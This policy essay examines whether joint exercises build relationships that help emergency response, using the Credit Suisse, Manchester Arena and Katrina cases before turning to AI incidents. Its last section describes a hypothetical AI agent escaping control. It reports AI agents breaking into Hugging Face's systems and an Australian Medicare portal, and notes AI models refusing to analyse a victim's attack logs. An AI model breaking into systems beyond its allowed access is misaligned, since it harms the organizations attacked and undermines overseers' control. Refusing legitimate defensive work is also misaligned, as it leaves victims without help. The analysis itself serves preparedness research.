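After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on a way to handle the failure of a global bank without making taxpayers pay. The authorities write off the shareholders' stakes and turn certain bondholders into the new owners, so the bank can reopen with enough capital. Regulators from each global bank's home country and the main countries where it does business form a crisis management group. In ordinary times, the group plans for the bank's failure and shares information, much as emergency managers do before a flood.

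FINMA, the Swiss regulator, began intensive meetings of the crisis management group for Credit Suisse in summer 2022, before customers withdrew large sums from the bank that October. FINMA and the British and American authorities worked through the legal problems of imposing losses on investors in several countries. On Saturday 18 March 2023, after a second run on the bank, the group's members received near-final documents for a plan that the authorities could have carried out the next day.

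Instead, that Sunday, the rival bank UBS agreed to buy Credit Suisse, backed by a government guarantee and huge central bank loans. The Swiss authorities thought a merger was more likely to calm the markets. According to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023), the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, did not want her country to experiment by becoming the first to close a global bank.

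The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, reviewed these events in *2023 Bank Failures* (2023). It concluded that earlier planning and exercises had helped the authorities act quickly, especially across borders. Foreign regulators understood the Swiss proposals well and supported them because of early contact through the group. FINMA had also told the group about the possible merger, so members knew about both options. The contacts were therefore useful even though the authorities did not carry out the plan they had made together.

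The plan was still useful. FINMA would have enforced it that Sunday if the merger talks had failed, so the Swiss could negotiate without risking a disorderly collapse on Monday morning. The group had also produced valuations and legal drafts that would have been valuable even to regulators who had never met. The board's review concerns cooperation between institutions and gives no example of one official relying on another because they knew each other personally.

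The group also had gaps. FINMA invited the American securities regulator to join only in November 2022, after the first run on the bank. The regulator then took some time to join because its commissioners had to approve the group's formal agreements, a step that officials could not skip even if they knew each other. The board recommended contacting more authorities outside the group, and reaching those in Asia early enough, because their markets open first. As at Minneapolis, people who had prepared together cooperated well, but the emergency also affected people who had not taken part in the preparation.

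### Why people credit relationships

Interviews after an emergency are a good way to learn how someone used a relationship, such as when a state official phoned a city official he knew, or a driver acted on a friend's warning. But nobody can observe how the same emergency would have gone if these people had been strangers. The person interviewed has to imagine it, usually after learning that everything turned out well.

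Crediting relationships is also unusually agreeable. A fire chief who does so is praising himself, the police chief and everyone else in the room, which he wouldn't be if he credited the radios or luck. The explanation may still be true, but responders would probably give it quite often even if relationships had made little difference.

For Minneapolis, the U.S. Fire Administration listed 34 interviewees, 32 from city, county or state agencies and two from the Coast Guard. It listed no survivors, victims' relatives or Red Cross staff. Those groups might not have known much about who trusted whom, but they could have described the results, such as how many times a family had to repeat information about a missing person.

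The publisher, the U.S. Fire Administration, also had an interest in the answer, because it belongs to FEMA, which ran the 2002 course that the investigators praised. Local authorities also review its investigations in draft. The investigators listed 11 problems alongside 19 successes, but they described the problems as specific failures, such as missing triage tags, and the relationships as a general cause of success. They could also have asked whether familiarity had contributed to the failures, for instance by making ambulance crews comfortable with phoning hospitals directly.

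Several accounts of the same emergency may not be independent. Doyle also concluded that the 2002 course had begun to build the relationships that helped in 2007. He interviewed only the mayor's chief of staff and Rocco Forté, who ran the city's operations centre and had also spoken to the federal investigators. Mayhew, who wrote about trust at Coal Canyon, was one of the 12 people who wrote the official investigation, Myers, Draeger and colleagues' *Coal Canyon Fire* (2012). He therefore knew the accident in detail, but his article is not independent of the investigation. The Financial Stability Board was judging a system it had designed, in consultation with the authorities that had used it.

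Arlington County's 475 interviews probably helped the reviewers establish when things happened and who was where. But if responders generally overestimate the value of knowing one another, interviewing more of them will not correct the overestimate and will make reviewers more confident in it. Senior representatives of the participating organizations also checked the final draft, although the review did have outside help. After the Waldo Canyon wildfire, Colorado Springs allowed only its own personnel to examine its response, according to an article discussed by Wildfire Today.

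Investigators could get better evidence by asking about particular requests before asking for general explanations. For each important request, they could find out whom the responder contacted, how the two knew each other, and whom the responder would have tried next. Phone records and radio recordings would show how long the request took. The relationship probably saved little time if the responder could have reached an equally capable stranger just as easily, but it may have mattered a great deal if there was nobody else to ask or if the request required the other person to take a serious risk.

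To show that relationships helped, researchers would also have to look at responses that went badly. Suppose 100 cities each suffer a disaster, and in 80 of them the emergency agencies know one another well. Half of those 80 cities respond well, as do half of the other 20, so relationships make no difference. Yet 40 of the 50 successful cities have good relationships, and their officials may sincerely credit those relationships for the success. Someone who read only about the successes might be impressed, but 40 of the 50 cities that responded badly also have good relationships.

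## Manchester 2017 and Hurricane Katrina: joint exercises with mixed results

At 10:31 p.m. on 22 May 2017, a suicide bomber killed 22 people as a crowd of 14,000 was leaving a pop concert at Manchester Arena in England. The city's hospitals had practised for such an attack eight weeks earlier and were ready for the injured. The police, fire and ambulance services had practised too, but they failed to work together, and fire crews took more than two hours to reach the scene. These responses to the same attack allow a rough comparison of what different exercises had achieved.

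### Two exercises for the hospitals

In March 2017 the health service held two exercises in Manchester to try out a draft plan for sharing casualties among hospitals. The plan set the number of patients each hospital would take in the first two hours. Exercise Elsa, on 22 March, was a tabletop exercise with about 400 imaginary casualties. Its 108 participants, mostly commanders, came from health organizations across the region. In Exercise Socrates, an operations-based exercise a week later, ambulance staff sent 187 imaginary victims of a bombing and shooting at Manchester airport to different hospitals, which received the patients' details in real time and practised deciding whom to treat first.

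Skryabina, Betts and colleagues surveyed health staff between August and December 2017 for *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (2020). Of the 86 who answered, 79 had responded to the Manchester bombing and the other seven to two attacks in London that year. Thirty-six had taken part in a recent exercise, 33 of them in Elsa, Socrates or both. The table shows some of the average ratings, where higher is better.

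| | Took part in an exercise (36) | Did not (50) |
|---|---|---|
| Own training for the response | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| Own performance | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Organization's internal communication | 3.86 | 4.00 |
| Organization's communication with others | 3.42 | 3.64 |
| Clear about their main role | 92% | 90% |

Only the difference in training is too large to put down to chance (*p* = 0.001). The researchers compared 18 such measures, but even among that many, a difference this strong would be unlikely to arise by chance.

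Participants rated communication with other organizations slightly lower, though they might be expected to rate it higher if exercises build useful relationships between organizations. The difference could easily be chance, because given the spread of the answers, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 points lower to 0.3 points higher.

The comparison would probably have missed a benefit anyway, because many participants and non-participants worked in the same hospitals that night and were rating the same communication. If a manager who had been at Socrates dealt smoothly with the ambulance service, her colleagues would have rated the communication just as highly as she did. Staff described such shared benefits in interviews. One consultant said that colleagues who had missed the exercises were glad to work with someone who knew what to do.

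Of the 28 people surveyed who had been at Socrates, 24 said it had made a difference to their response, compared with five of 13 for Elsa. If new acquaintances were the main benefit, one would expect the opposite, because a tabletop exercise like Elsa gives people more time to talk and get to know one another. But the numbers are small, eight people attended both, and Elsa was mostly for commanders, while most of the people surveyed had hands-on roles.

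### What hospital staff credited

Skryabina and a colleague analysed 21 interviews, 13 of them with people who had taken part in exercises. The benefits interviewees described included the chance to practise (11 interviews), knowing what to do (ten) and having a plan ready (eight). Seven people said they changed procedures during the response because of what they had learned, and four mentioned faults that staff had fixed after an exercise.

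Relationships were not a separate theme, but participants did mention them. One arrived at the hospital to find "people there that I'd seen in Operation Socrates". They looked at one another, agreed that they had done this before and got on with it. Another said that many staff in such a huge hospital never met, and that Socrates had helped them appreciate one another's roles. An exercise can evidently introduce people who already work in the same building.

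In the first case, however, people seem to have felt reassured because their colleagues had practised the same response. They might have felt just as confident in a stranger who had practised it separately.

In Minneapolis, by contrast, all the responders who were asked why things had gone well named relationships. The type of work may explain the difference. At the bridge, several agencies had to divide up a rescue that no single agency was responsible for, whereas most of the Manchester staff were treating patients in their own hospitals. The Manchester interviewers also asked mainly about training and exercises, which would have encouraged people to talk about practice.

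The casualty plan made some relationships unnecessary. One interviewee said ambulance controllers did not have to phone hospitals to ask whether they could take ten patients, because the hospitals already knew that ten were coming. Direct calls between crews and hospitals had caused confusion in Minneapolis.

Socrates gave people the confidence to use the plan, which was still a draft in May. One interviewee said that nobody would have decided to follow it that night without the results of the exercise. The official Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022) agreed that the plan had worked well, sending patients to the hospitals best equipped for their injuries, where staff were waiting. But the Inquiry was concerned about how long patients had waited at the scene.

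The exercise also had more specific benefits. One doctor learned to keep operating theatre space free for patients with head injuries, and said this changed which patients went to surgery on the night of the attack. Blood transfusion staff had found and fixed some simple faults. Another staff member panicked for a couple of minutes, then found an action card (a written list of what to do) and "fell into training mode". The same person was unsure whether this would have worked six months after the exercise.

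The evidence that exercises improved the response consists of what staff said about their own work, so Skryabina and colleagues overstate their results when they call them "strong objective evidence". Their own list of the study's limitations includes self-reporting and selection bias. Three of the five researchers worked for Public Health England's emergency response department when the exercises took place, though they did not help to run them. The inquiry's separate finding about the casualty plan is stronger evidence, but it shows only that the plan worked.

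The study provides little evidence about relationships between organizations, because 64 of the 86 respondents worked for hospital trusts and only five for ambulance services. The survey also did not cover the police or fire services, whose failure to work together was the worst part of the response that night.

### The police, fire and ambulance services

Under the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Principles (JESIP), British emergency services had agreed that their commanders should meet in one place during a major incident, share what they knew and assess the risks jointly. In Manchester the commanders did not meet in one place, and they had no effective way of communicating from a distance.

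The response began well. Armed police were inside the Arena within about 12 minutes. They quickly established that there were no gunmen in the foyer where the bomb had exploded, and guarded its entrances. Unarmed officers were already there helping the injured. But only one paramedic was in the foyer during the first 44 minutes, and only three went in to treat people before the evacuation. Police officers, Arena staff and members of the public carried the injured out on advertising boards, crowd barriers and tables.

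Firefighters had proper stretchers and training in moving casualties, but according to Security Middle East's *Manchester Bombing Inquiry*, the fire service had sent its engines to a station three miles away to wait for more information. The Manchester Arena Inquiry found that most of the other responders did not notice the firefighters were missing. It concluded that John Atkinson, one of the 22 who died, would probably have survived with a better response, and that there was a remote possibility that Saffie-Rose Roussos could have been saved.

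Much of the trouble centred on one police inspector, the Force Duty Officer, who takes initial command of a major incident. He declared Operation Plato, the procedure for an attack by roaming terrorists, but did not tell the fire and ambulance services. This Is Lancashire reported from the inquiry that they tried to contact him but could not get through. The British Transport Police, who were responsible for the area around the Arena, had no direct line from their control room to the other services, so staff there had to dial 999 and queue with the public.

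Sir John Saunders, who chaired the inquiry, ruled that the inspector "simply had too much to do", according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*. The inspector denied being overwhelmed.

### What Winchester Accord had shown

Greater Manchester Police had taken part in more than 100 relevant exercises in the two years before the bombing. One of the largest was Exercise Winchester Accord in May 2016, which simulated an attack by suicide bombers and gunmen on the Trafford Centre, a shopping centre. The Independent reported that the scenario followed the attacks in Paris the previous November.

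Several things went wrong in the exercise that went wrong again in the real attack a year later. A police inspector refused to let the fire and ambulance services in, which delayed them by 90 minutes, according to ITV News' *Arena Inquiry* (2021). Both services had been expecting a call from the Force Duty Officer or a firearms commander, a fire officer said in evidence reported in Counter Terror Business' *Manchester terrorism training exercise 'quite a disaster'*. The duty officer had too much to do, as in the attack. Saunders called the exercise a "disaster" and a "significant missed opportunity" to prepare for this problem.

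Inspectors carrying out a national review also warned the police that year, telling an assistant chief constable six months before the bombing that the force relied too heavily on its duty officer, according to Ng (2021) in *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry*. The chief constable in office when the inquiry published its findings accepted that the force had not acted on the lessons of earlier exercises, according to Police Professional's *Chief constable apologises ‘unreservedly’ for ‘inadequate’ response to Manchester Arena bombing*.

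Winchester Accord may have introduced police officers to firefighters and paramedics. It may also have left some of them on worse terms, because of the hour and a half spent waiting outside. Nobody seems to have measured either effect. The exercise brought all three services together, but it did not prevent them from working apart a year later.

### Who was on duty

One possible reason is that the people who took the first calls had not taken part in the exercises. The inquiry found that many of the non-specialists who responded knew little or nothing about the plans. It recommended that the ambulance service include non-specialist staff in joint exercises and that North West Fire Control, which sends out fire engines, also take part. Deka Chambers' *Preventing and Responding to Terrorism* (2022), a presentation by the fire service's barristers, also lists the absence of control rooms from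 exercises among the main failures.

Control rooms are an especially bad group to leave out of joint exercises, because even a commander who knows her counterparts well can do little in the first half hour if the person answering the phone has never heard of them and does not pass on the message.

A related problem is that someone has to do the duty officer's job at every hour of the week, which takes at least five people working 40 hours each. Training just one of them, or introducing just one to the fire service, is not nearly enough.

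Hospitals had an advantage here, because they had at least some time to call in extra staff while ambulances were on their way. One of the staff who came in that night recognized colleagues from Socrates. A control room, by contrast, has to make its most important decisions with whoever is on shift. The mismatch between the staff who exercised and those on duty would therefore matter less to the hospitals, even if it were just as large.

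A direct test would compare the attendance lists from Winchester Accord and the other joint exercises with the duty rosters for 22 May. If many officers appeared on both and still did not contact one another, that would be strong evidence against the idea that joint exercises create useful relationships. If few officers appeared on both, the response that night would be a poor test of the idea.

### Whether relationships could have helped

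The services had the information they needed, but the commanders who were holding people back did not have it. The police commander in the foyer, the firearms officers and the one paramedic all thought it was safe enough for rescuers without special protection to work there. None of the commanders who were holding people back asked the police commander for his opinion.

Personal trust ought to help in this situation. A fire commander deciding whether to send a crew into possible gunfire might have believed a police officer he had known for ten years, and could have called that officer's mobile instead of going through the overloaded duty officer. Senior fire officers did make many mobile calls that night, but the ones the inquiry examined were to one another, and afterwards they often disagreed about what they had said.

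Andrea Bradbury, a counter-terrorism officer who had retired two months earlier, did find an unofficial way to pass on what she had seen. She was collecting her daughter from the concert when the bomb injured her legs. She phoned the on-call counter-terrorism officer in neighbouring Lancashire three times to report that there had been a single explosion, and later that night she went to the Manchester police headquarters to tell officers in person. She may have known the officer in Lancashire, or just known which number to call. Either way, her experience gave her a route into the police that most members of the public did not have, but firefighters still did not arrive for two hours.

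A shared radio channel was another possible remedy, because it would have let a fire officer speak to the police without knowing any of them. Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's list of improvements since 2017 includes a channel for all three services, which their control rooms test three times a day, and a dedicated line to the Force Duty Officer. According to *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry*, the service also now places a liaison officer with the duty officer. All three changes would still work if the staff involved were replaced.

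The inquiry mostly recommended measures of this kind. It explicitly asked for a better working relationship in only one of its 44 recommendations on local matters, which concerned the Arena's medical contractor and the ambulance service. In others it asked for clearer plans, more training and better records. At national level, it suggested that officials consider an app with contact details for every commander on duty or on call. If the app worked, commanders could find the right number without having met.

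The inquiry still thought relationships mattered. It wanted the services to respect one another's views, particularly about risk, and to understand what each could contribute. But trust between officers is harder to bring about by order than a practical change such as installing a telephone line.

### How much the first reviews missed

Lord Kerslake led an earlier review of the response at the request of the mayor of Greater Manchester. He relied on people taking part voluntarily and reported in March 2018. That month the police told him they could prove that they had informed the fire and ambulance services about Operation Plato within minutes. The claim was false, and the police corrected it on the next working day, but the Manchester Arena Inquiry found it alarming that senior officers had not known such a basic fact more than nine months after the attack.

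By then, the police and the other services had held formal debriefs. Some of their questionnaires lacked critical detail, and the debriefs missed several of the problems Saunders later found, though he did not think that people were unwilling to learn. Notes of important phone calls were also wrong, which investigators discovered only because the calls had been recorded.

This is a reason to be cautious about studies of successful responses that rely mainly on interviews. If senior police officers could be wrong about whether a crucial message had gone out, a fire chief could be wrong about whether a friendship had saved time. Investigators are also less likely to check recordings when everyone is pleased with the result.

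### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, thirteen months before Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, people from about 50 federal, state, local and voluntary organizations spent five days in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, working through a very similar disaster. In the scenario, an invented storm called Hurricane Pam sent water over the levees and drove more than a million people from their homes. The participants drafted plans during the exercise for search and rescue, medical care, shelter and other needs, and intended to finish them at later meetings.

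FEMA postponed some of those meetings because it lacked the money, and important parts of the plan were still incomplete when Katrina struck on 29 August 2005. A House of Representatives committee that investigated the response concluded in 2006 that officials had only partly applied the lessons of Pam.

Transport was one of the worst gaps. Planners knew that many people in New Orleans had no car, but had not settled who would provide buses and drivers after a flood. According to a Senate investigation, FEMA did not ask the federal transport department for buses until early Wednesday, two days after the storm hit. By then thousands were stranded in the Superdome, the city's football stadium.

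The parts of the plan that participants had worked out in more detail were more useful. Rescuers took people by boat to the nearest high ground, as they had discussed during Pam, and health officials set up medical staging areas on university campuses. But the rescue depended on buses to take people onward from there, and the plan did not include arrangements for them. Without enough buses, many survivors waited for hours or days on motorway overpasses.

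Some local officials told the House committee that they had regarded Pam as a kind of contract, which the federal government then broke. Bringing people together in an exercise carries this risk. A federal official who promises help within two days may be sincere and well liked but have no authority over the trucks needed to deliver it. If the help doesn't come, the local official may trust federal colleagues less than if they had never met.

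Participants had a week to get to know one another during the exercise, but this could not make up for the lack of buses, which nobody had arranged. The exercise also included only a small part of the eventual response network. Even if all 50 organizations from Baton Rouge were among the 1,577 that Butts and colleagues counted, they would have made up only about 3 percent. And where the storm had knocked out the telephones, knowing someone did not make them any easier to call.

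### Exercises that nobody followed up

The two disasters differed greatly in scale, but before each one an exercise had revealed a serious problem that officials did not solve in time. Hospitals in Manchester, however, had solved some of the problems revealed by their exercises.

| Exercise | What it revealed | Before the emergency | In the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates, March 2017 | Faults in supplying blood | Staff fixed them | Staff could concentrate on getting blood to patients |
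| Winchester Accord, May 2016 | Too much work for the police duty officer | The police still relied on one officer | Other services could not reach him |
| Hurricane Pam, July 2004 | The need to move flood survivors by bus | Planners had not settled who would provide the buses | Survivors waited for transport |

The hospitals had the least time to make changes after their exercise. Socrates took place 54 days before the bombing, while the police had about a year after Winchester Accord and officials in Louisiana had 13 months. But the transfusion staff could fix their own procedures. Giving the duty officer more help would have required money and a decision by senior police officers, and arranging buses required agreement between several levels of government. Skryabina and colleagues noticed that within the hospitals, too, people mostly changed things under their own control.

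The comparison isn't entirely fair to the emergency services. Hospital staff were doing familiar work in a safe building, while the police had to consider whether gunmen were loose in the city. The police might have struggled even with more staff and a better telephone line.

Hindsight can also make missed lessons seem more obvious than they were. If each of the 100 or so police exercises produced five lessons, the force had about 500 to deal with, and after any disaster investigators could probably find a few that matched what went wrong. Failing to act on one of the 500 would not necessarily be negligent. But the problem of the overloaded duty officer was harder to miss, because it appeared in a major exercise and inspectors then raised it directly with a senior officer.

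Neither disaster is evidence against planning itself. Manchester's casualty plan worked, partly because hospitals had tested it and knew what share of the casualties each would take. The inquiry criticised the other services because some people did not know the plans, some of the plans were unclear, and people who did understand them did not always follow them. In Louisiana, the problem was largely an unfinished plan.

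The evidence against the usefulness of relationships is weaker still, because nobody recorded who knew whom. It is still a reason not to assume that joint exercises will produce relationships strong enough to make up for a missing bus contract or a busy phone line. Relationships might be more useful in the months before an emergency. One hospital interviewee said that people had met to discuss major incidents for the first time in five years, and that this had started everyone thinking about what needed to change. Similarly, a fire chief who gets on well with a senior police officer could keep asking when the duty officer will get an assistant.

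Repeating an exercise is the simplest way to check whether anyone has fixed the problem, provided the participants are the staff who would be working anyway. In November 2017, six months after the bombing, Greater Manchester's police, fire and ambulance services and the fire control room held Exercise Powerhouse, an unannounced test of their first response to a major terrorist attack. An unannounced exercise leaves little time for introductions, but it tests whether the staff on duty can reach one another.

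## Preparing AI companies, researchers and officials for an AI emergency

Manchester's police, firefighters and paramedics knew long before the bombing that they would have to work together, but an AI emergency would involve people who seldom work with each other. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as an event that could be expected to kill at least dozens of people or cause billions of dollars in damage. For example, AI could give malicious people the knowledge to build weapons of mass destruction, or an AI system could escape its creators' control and acquire resources for itself.

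Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself, escapes from the company that built it and runs on rented computers abroad. The company's staff know the model and have logs of what it did. They can shut down the copies on their own machines but not the ones abroad. Officials can warn banks and hospitals, and may have the legal power to make the owner of the rented computers switch them off. But they can't easily tell whether the company has found every copy. Outside evaluators, who test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, can give a more independent judgement if the company lets them see the logs. Any organization the agent has attacked also has evidence in its own records.

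In an AI emergency, company staff, researchers and officials would have to make awkward requests of one another. A company might be asked to hand over embarrassing logs, and an official might be asked to act on an evaluator's half-finished analysis. If Granovetter is right about trust, past personal dealings should matter most for requests like these.

### Exercises so far

The US government held its first AI tabletop exercise with private companies in June 2024. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, brought more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Virginia for four hours. They worked through a security incident involving an AI system and practised sharing information. Washington Technology's *CISA conducts AI-driven cyber tabletop exercise with government and industry* (2024) names 13 of the companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with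 the FBI, the National Security Agency and three other government bodies.

CISA wanted to use the results of the exercise in a playbook for responding to AI incidents, and planned a second exercise to test the playbook. The agency also wanted to build relationships. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, told CyberScoop that part of the work was "tying them in", meaning connecting companies new to the field with ones the agency had worked with for years. But the exercise lasted four hours, so the 50 participants had little time to get to know one another.

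In January 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, held an exercise with Fairfax County, Virginia. The center's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025) describes public safety leaders, federal officials and AI experts discussing how AI could delay emergency services or undermine public trust in them. They met in a building that several of the county's emergency agencies share, so many of the local participants probably knew one another already, but they were less likely to know the AI experts. Alongside a Washington symposium, the Institute for Security and Technology ran a simulation in which participants had to interpret ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control over AI.

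RAND, an American research organization, has concentrated on government decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reported on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which participants acted as a committee of the National Security Council and recommended a response. Another report with the same main title (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) described ten exercises about an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Their 119 participants were senior officials, analysts and subject experts. If the ten groups were about the same size and nobody attended twice, only about 650 of the 7,021 possible pairs of participants were in the same exercise.

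European governments have held similar exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In each, 15 to 20 officials played Cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional government-backed AI model for cyberattacks. The aim was to give officials practical experience of the problems AI could cause. This is useful practice for a minister's adviser, but it doesn't introduce the adviser to the staff who work nights at an AI company.

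*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported on preparations by top executives at AI companies. According to Raw Story's summary of that report, *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), the executives were rehearsing how the public and Washington might turn on them after a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack on services such as banking. An executive who rehearses only this will have thought about officials mainly as opponents.

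None of the organizers seems to have published figures on whom participants knew before an exercise or contacted afterwards. As with fire and flood exercises, there is therefore no good evidence that AI exercises create relationships. Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of how quickly organizations reached one another.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* dates the attack to Saturday 11 July and cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face stopped the attack two days after detecting it. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police and other authorities, hired forensic specialists and told the public on 16 July, when it did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

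OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a conference talk by OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff identified an attack on their own systems and began cancelling the passwords and keys that the agents had obtained. The next day they asked Hugging Face for help with the ones that belonged to it. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because of the breach, and OpenAI realized only then that the two incidents were the same.

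Getting in touch was therefore easier than finding out who was responsible. About nine days passed between the attack and OpenAI's discovery that its agents had carried it out, and the two companies don't appear to have been in contact about it during the first five. Before that discovery, a Hugging Face employee with a friend at OpenAI could not have told them that OpenAI's agents were responsible, because neither company knew.

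The four days from 16 to 20 July are more relevant to relationships. Each company had part of the evidence, and they put it together almost by accident. Security staff who knew each other well might have compared notes in more detail on the first day, but this is speculation, since OpenAI may not have had the matching records until the 19th. If it already had them then, an automatic exchange of stolen credentials between the companies could have found the match even if their staff didn't know each other.

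OpenAI had taken part in CISA's exercise two years earlier. Washington Technology did not name Hugging Face among the participants, though its list may have been incomplete. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thanked OpenAI for working with his company "on this and other topics", so the two companies probably had some earlier contact.

Hugging Face also needed help from a company that was not involved in the attack. Its staff tried to analyse their logs with models from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, but the models refused because the logs contained real attack commands. The staff used a Chinese model instead. A contact at Anthropic might have been able to arrange an exception, but a standard procedure for victims of an attack might have worked too. OpenAI (2026) later gave Hugging Face access to its models under a programme for trusted cyber defenders. If it had done so before July,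 Hugging Face might not have needed a contact's help.

### The Australian Medicare portal

The second incident was much slower. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The dates in the table come from government emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

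| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 at most |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 at least |
| From the email until the prime minister's office and the national AI and cybersecurity bodies knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

The first two figures are limits because OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, perhaps earlier. Its staff found the breach while reviewing billions of past runs, and knowing an Australian official would not have helped them find it sooner.

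It might have helped in the following month, when OpenAI knew about the breach and Australia didn't. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned to tell people even when its information was incomplete, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Ringing someone familiar to say "we may have a problem" is easier than sending a formal notice that could turn out to be wrong. But OpenAI's managers or lawyers might still have prevented the call.

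Better contacts would probably have made the clearest difference in the last nine days. OpenAI's email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday, in an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia found it on Friday afternoon during a daily check, and confirmed the weakness the following Tuesday. The email had not gone to the agency's cybersecurity centre, which worked around the clock. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email. If someone at OpenAI had known one official at the institute, or if there had been a published emergency number for AI companies to call, a phone call could have reached the right people within hours.

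The delay also damaged relations between the company and the government. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, thought OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach. Government staff worried that the company would make an announcement while officials were still preparing theirs. In its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI offered to work with Australia on how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. The two sides may now know each other much better than they would have through an exercise, but they are on worse terms.

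### Alerts under the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety and security. The text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to information sharing, reporting and early warning. The passage on alerts is weaker. The signatories recognize the value of companies and governments sharing timely information about serious incidents, both among themselves and with each other, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The passage names no contact points and sets no time limits.

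Accounts differ on who signed the declaration. The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies, while *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports six countries and ten companies. Both lists include OpenAI and Hugging Face but omit Australia, the United States, China, Google and Meta. If the declaration had existed in June, it would have covered both parties to the Hugging Face break-in but only one party to the Medicare breach.

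About 50 people joined the discussions by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Contact at this level could help a company decide to tell a government about an incident, but it is unlikely to help an engineer find the right official at night.

Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends preparing for AI crises by setting up diplomatic back-channels and networks in which technical experts and policymakers stay in touch. It also wants governments to draft agreements in advance, so that they don't have to negotiate from scratch during a crisis.

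### How AI differs from fire and rescue

Most of the evidence on relationships comes from wildfires, hurricanes and other emergencies in which responders have little to gain from one another's failures. Nobody has measured how much of this evidence applies to AI emergencies, so the judgements that follow are inferences.

AI companies compete for customers and staff, and one company's embarrassing incident may help another's sales. Competition makes people reluctant to share information, so relationships between companies are harder to build. It also makes those relationships more valuable, since trust matters most when someone has something to lose by helping. On balance, competition strengthens the case for introducing the companies' security teams to one another. The teams share a problem, because Anthropic's agents have broken into other organizations' websites too.

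The company that has to raise the alarm may also have caused the emergency. A fire chief can ask the next county for engines without admitting fault, but OpenAI's email to Services Australia was an admission. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without it. Officials can't call a contact about an incident they don't know about, so a relationship helps only if the company decides to use it.

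Legal action further weakens the case for relying on relationships formed in exercises. Some officials are suing AI companies, and Australia is considering whether the Medicare breach broke its laws. An engineer who would otherwise gladly explain a problem to an acquaintance in government may have been told to leave all such calls to the company's lawyers. A legal duty to report, with some protection for what companies disclose early, would probably do more to change this than another exercise.

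People in AI also change jobs often, which weakens the case for one-off introductions, especially since ties fade even when both people stay in their jobs. But someone who moves from a company to a government institute still has contacts at the company and knows how it works. Many of the links between units that Krackhardt's chapter describes arose this way. Job changes may therefore connect companies and governments better than exercises do, at least until those contacts change jobs too.

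Nobody knows which AI emergency to rehearse. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that comprehensive emergency protocols could reduce the risks. A protocol can specify who calls whom, but the people who write it can't foresee every problem. A person who knows whom to ask can be useful in many different emergencies, which strengthens the case for relationships over very detailed plans.

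The same uncertainty makes it hard to decide whom to invite to an exercise. By October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about incidents involving its agents, including an Australian health statistics service that few people would have thought to invite. It makes more sense to invite organizations that can reach many others, such as national AI institutes and cybersecurity agencies.

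### Close ties and oversight

Officials may have to investigate an AI company they exercise with, fine it or order it to switch off a profitable model. Fire departments don't usually regulate the organizations they exercise with. If an official depends on a friend at the company for early warnings, strict enforcement could end both the friendship and the warnings. The official may also hope to work at the company one day. Bank regulators face a similar conflict when they prepare for the failure of a bank they supervise, as the Swiss did with Credit Suisse.

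Outside evaluators have less power than regulators and depend more on the company's goodwill. OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page analysis focuses on how the agents worked together. It was not meant to cover 16 to 20 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face were working out what had happened. This limit may have had nothing to do with friendship, but a company that chooses what evaluators may study can also choose different evaluators next time, which gives them a reason not to be too difficult. OpenAI announced that the groups would publish the terms of their engagement, so that readers could see such limits.

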